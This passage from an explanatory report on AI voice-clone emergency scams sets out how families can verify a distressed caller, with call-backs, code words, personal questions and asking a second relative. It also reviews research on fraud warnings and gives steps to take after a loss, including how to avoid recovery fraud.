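A fraudster would have to learn the word, perhaps from a hacked email account, or trick the victim into saying it. He could also claim that the crash had left him too confused to remember it. A real relative might forget it too, so a caller's failure to give the word doesn't prove fraud, but it is a reason to call back.

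Clara Moskowitz, an editor quoted in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, agreed with her parents and sister on a safe word based on a funny story from her father's childhood, hoping they would remember it when they needed it. A family story is probably easier to recall than a random word, though relatives may have told it to other people.

A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, said older adults she knew had received fake emergency calls with what she believed were AI-generated voices. Her family then set up code words without any official guidance. Saitama Prefectural Police in Japan also recommend a family password, in a leaflet about ordinary phone fraud.

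The bigger weakness is that the listener has to think to ask for the word. LaRubbio and colleagues report that their participants considered shared knowledge a strong protection, but note that it helps only someone who already suspects the call. A call-back has the same weakness, but the listener has more time for it. Even after the "lawyer" took over, McCaw could have told him to get the word from his client, which a real lawyer could have done.

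### Asking a personal question

A family that never agreed on a code word can ask the caller a personal question, which needs no preparation. A good question is about something the relative would know and a stranger couldn't look up, such as what the two of them ate the last time they met. Birthdays and schools are poor choices because the answers may be on social media.

One woman in LaRubbio and colleagues' study described a caller who posed as her grandson and seemed offended that she didn't know his name. When she replied that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, he hung up. Her question worked because she refused to supply the name, as Neil and Ellsen had done.

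A caller who has researched the family may do better. According to Bruno Aiezza, the Montreal caller who used his son's nicknames also switched between English and Italian as his son would. CTV News' *AI suspected in new grandparent scams in Montreal* reports that the grandmother became suspicious when the caller wanted her to go to a bank, because her real grandson knew she couldn't with her limited mobility. A nickname that the caller volunteers is weak proof, because he chose what to mention.

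A question with a false premise can be harder for a scammer to answer through research. If Mike had no daughter, McCaw could have asked the caller how his daughter was. The real Mike would have been puzzled, while an impostor might have said she was fine. But asking such a question takes some composure, and a vague answer from someone who claims to be injured may not show whether he is an impostor.

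### Asking a second relative

The last check is to tell someone else the whole story before going to the bank. A sibling or neighbour hasn't heard the frightening voice and may notice that the payment makes no sense. They can also phone the supposed victim while the first person deals with the caller.

One of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants suggested asking the caller who else in the family knew, then phoning that person. To defeat this check, a fraudster has to keep the victim from talking, which is why callers mention supposed gag orders. If the caller says that nobody else may know, that is a reason to tell someone. The check can also fail if the second relative panics too, or if the two relatives only discuss how to raise the money.

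A survey by Japan's Nara Prefectural Police, *特殊詐欺のアンケート結果令和４年中* (2023), found that 93.3 per cent of 149 victims of phone and similar frauds in 2022 had consulted nobody. Among 1,472 people who contacted the police before losing money, 44.1 per cent had consulted someone and another 34.5 per cent had recognised the fraud themselves.

The difference is large, but the people in the second group all went to the police, so they may be more willing to ask for help in general. Consulting someone also doesn't guarantee that a person will avoid being defrauded. In a survey of 106 fraud victims published by Kagoshima Prefecture, 37 per cent said they had consulted family or others, though the survey doesn't show whether they did so before paying.

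### When the checks could have saved McCaw's money

| Check | What a fraudster would need | First payment, $6,000 | Second payment, $6,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-back | Control of Mike's number, or a landline that stays open | Any time before the courier left with the cash | Any time before the second handover |
| Code word | The word, or an excuse she accepted | While "Mike" was speaking, or through the "lawyer" | When the callers asked for more |
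| Personal question | The answer, or an excuse she accepted | While "Mike" was speaking, or through the "lawyer" | When the callers asked for more |
| Second relative | Her silence, or a relative who also believed the story | Before the courier left with the cash | Any time before the second handover |

The second payment should have been easier to stop. The first payment of $6,000 was supposed to get Mike out of custody, so by the time the callers mentioned a lawsuit, he should have been free to answer his phone. McCaw could have asked him about the lawsuit before borrowing $6,250 to defend him.

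Families have more chances to discover a fraud that goes on longer, though some don't discover it in time. The Newmarket couple who lost close to $100,000 made four payments over two months to a supposed RCMP officer. Talking to their grandson at any point during that time would have saved the money they had not yet paid.

### Whether advice changes what people do

Searches for this report found no trial that tested family code words or measured how often people told to call a relative back remember and follow that advice in an emergency. *PITCH* (2024), a study of detecting cloned voices, says that calling back and asking personal questions can often stop impersonations of loved ones, but it tested neither method. The case for calling back rests on sound reasoning about how phone networks work.

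Many victims have already heard a warning. In Japan, where the emergency scam is known as "it's me" fraud, Aichi Prefectural Police (2022) found that 92.5 per cent of victims knew about the method beforehand. In a Yamanashi Prefectural Police survey of 65 phone fraud victims, *アンケート結果* (2024), 77 per cent never considered during the call that it might be fraud, and 51 per cent had never discussed such fraud with their families.

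Warnings could still help even if nearly every victim knew about the scam, because these figures leave out people who weren't fooled. Suppose 97,000 out of 100,000 people know about the scam and 40 people fall for it, 37 of whom knew. The population figures are invented, but 37 out of 40 is 92.5 per cent, which matches the Aichi figure. The risk is then 37 in 97,000 for those who knew and 3 in 3,000, or 2.6 times as high, for those who didn't.

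Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing people who received advice with similar people who didn't. One well-known trial, *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022), tested short online lessons about investment fraud on a representative sample of American adults.

In a working paper by Burke and colleagues (2021), 1,976 people either watched a three-minute video, read the same information, or received no lesson. They then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to invest in several offers. For the fraudulent offers, the average rating was 5.41 without a lesson, 3.21 after the video and 3.03 after the text, a fall of roughly 40 per cent.

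Six months later, the effect of a single lesson had disappeared, but people who had also received a reminder at three months still rated the fraudulent offers 9.5 per cent lower than the group without a lesson. Nearly all of the remaining benefit was among people with higher financial literacy and cognitive test scores. The trial measured stated interest in investments, not responses to a phone call from a frightened relative.

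Two field experiments come closer to real behaviour:

- Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes a test on people who had previously fallen for telemarketing scams. Volunteers phoned some of them with a warning. Two or four weeks later, a researcher called with a fake offer of help in getting a government grant for US$279. People who had received a warning were less likely to accept outright. A warning about that particular scam worked only at two weeks, while one about a different scam still worked at four. It isn't obvious why the less relevant warning should last longer, so that result needs repeating.
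- DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues (2024), in *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization*, wrote to older Americans who had already paid mail fraudsters. The researchers counted who sent money again by checking return addresses on mail that postal inspectors had intercepted. Over four months, one letter cut repeat victimisation by 8.6 per cent, and a letter followed by five more mailings cut it by 22.4 per cent.

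DeLiema and colleagues' result is more persuasive because it measures what people did with their money. It also supports Burke and colleagues' finding that repetition helps. But even the longer campaign did not prevent most of the repeat fraud, and people who receive a letter about mail fraud have time to think, which someone on a scam call may not.

Practice may work better than a list of tips. Robb and Wendel (2021), in *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, had people judge simulated emails, then showed them which were fake and why. This four-and-a-half-minute training improved their detection of fraudulent emails without making them distrust real ones. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that it was the only one of four online programmes that worked. The benefit faded, however, and didn't carry over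 to letters or text messages, so there is little reason to expect email practice to help with a phone call. A family could rehearse an emergency call instead, though that is untested.

Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020), in *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, looked at why people fail to use warnings. They gave some participants a made-up warning that con artists use white letters on a black background to make readers gullible. Participants then saw an advertisement in that style and rated how manipulative it was on a seven-point scale. Among those who read it carefully, the warning raised the average rating from 4.20 to 5.01. Among those doing arithmetic at the same time, it made almost no difference, with averages of 4.35 and 4.47.

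Nearly all the people who had received the warning recognised it afterwards, so they hadn't forgotten it, but those who were distracted were less likely to think of it while looking at the advertisement. News of a brother's arrest is more distracting than arithmetic, and McCaw may well have known about emergency scams without connecting them to the call. A card beside the phone with Mike's number and the words "call him first" would leave her less to remember. It costs almost nothing, but it too is untested.

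### Removing recordings from the internet

Deleting videos can make a voice harder to clone if nobody has already copied them, but it doesn't protect against a human impressionist. The videos also have to be of the person being impersonated. Deleting recordings of McCaw would not have protected her from a clone of Mike's voice, because he would have had to delete recordings of himself.

Removing every recording of someone's voice is rarely practical. Friends and employers post videos, and CTV News notes that a scammer can also record someone in person or take a few seconds of audio from an answering machine. Ten seconds can be enough for a recognisable clone, so deleting most recordings may not help much if one remains.

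Some steps are still worth taking because they are easy. Mike could use the standard voicemail greeting instead of recording his own and limit who sees his videos. Hiding lists of relatives may be more useful, because names and family connections help even a caller who has no cloning software. People whose jobs require public speaking can't do much about recordings of their voices, so their families should rely on call-backs.

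### What to do after paying

Anyone who expects another pickup should call the police immediately and pay nothing more. If the money is already gone, the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre advises contacting the bank at once and reporting the fraud to the local police and the Centre.

The bank can't get the cash back, but it can look for other suspicious transactions, replace cards if the caller obtained their details, and restrict the account or line of credit to prevent another loss. The victim should also ask the bank to keep records of the withdrawals, which could matter in a later complaint. Calling the bank quickly is more important if any payment went by transfer.

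Local police have the best chance of finding the courier, especially if the victim reports the scam quickly. Saanich Police's *Quebec Man Convicted of Scam Targeting Seniors* describes two similar frauds in British Columbia in which a woman posing as a bail bondsperson collected money from victims' homes. Detectives began investigating on 28 February 2024, and information from the victims helped them identify a suspect. The next day, police arrested a man and a woman at Vancouver International Airport. A court later convicted the man of defrauding seniors of tens of thousands of dollars.

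Greater Sudbury Police Service's *20 year old woman arrested and charged in relation to grandparent scam* describes a victim who reported a call from someone posing as her granddaughter, a demand for $9,000 and a woman who came to her home. The victim could also give police the number the caller had used. Such reports can lead to an arrest even if police never identify the caller, but an arrest doesn't guarantee that the cash will be recovered.

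The victim should also report to the CAFC, even if the police are already involved, so that its analysts can compare the case with others.

Useful evidence can disappear within days. The victim should photograph the phone's call history, save any voicemail or text message, and keep withdrawal slips, packaging and delivery notices. A neighbour's doorbell camera may have recorded the courier's car. It also helps to write down the conversation, including who said the relative's name first, before discussing it much with others. A voicemail in the supposed relative's voice would be especially valuable because investigators could test it for cloning.

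Shame can delay these steps. *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud* (DeLiema and Kolluri, 2025) says that fraud often leaves victims deeply ashamed, which makes it hard for them to seek help or even acknowledge what the loss has done to them. The paper doesn't measure how many reports shame prevents. A family can make reporting easier by offering to sit with the victim during the call to the police, and by waiting until another day to ask how she could have believed the scam.

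### Recovery fraud

Someone who has lost money may soon hear from a person offering to get it back. The caller claims to represent the police, a bank, a government agency or a recovery company and asks for a fee, tax or deposit first. The CAFC calls this recovery fraud and warns that criminals sometimes pose as the CAFC itself.

Canadians reported losing about $25.9 million to recovery fraud in 2025 and $13.7 million in the first six months of 2026. If losses continued at that rate, the 2026 total would be $27.4 million, about 6 per cent more than the year before. These figures cover victims of every kind of fraud, so they don't show how often recovery fraud follows an emergency scam.

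The original callers know the victim's phone number, how much she paid and which story she believed. They could use those details themselves or sell them. CP24 also published McCaw's name, town and losses, so a stranger could call about "the $12,250 case" and sound well informed. There is no report that anyone has done so.

She can verify this call too by hanging up, calling the agency at a number she finds herself and asking whether it has a file on her case. The CAFC advises people never to pay anyone upfront to recover money lost to fraud.
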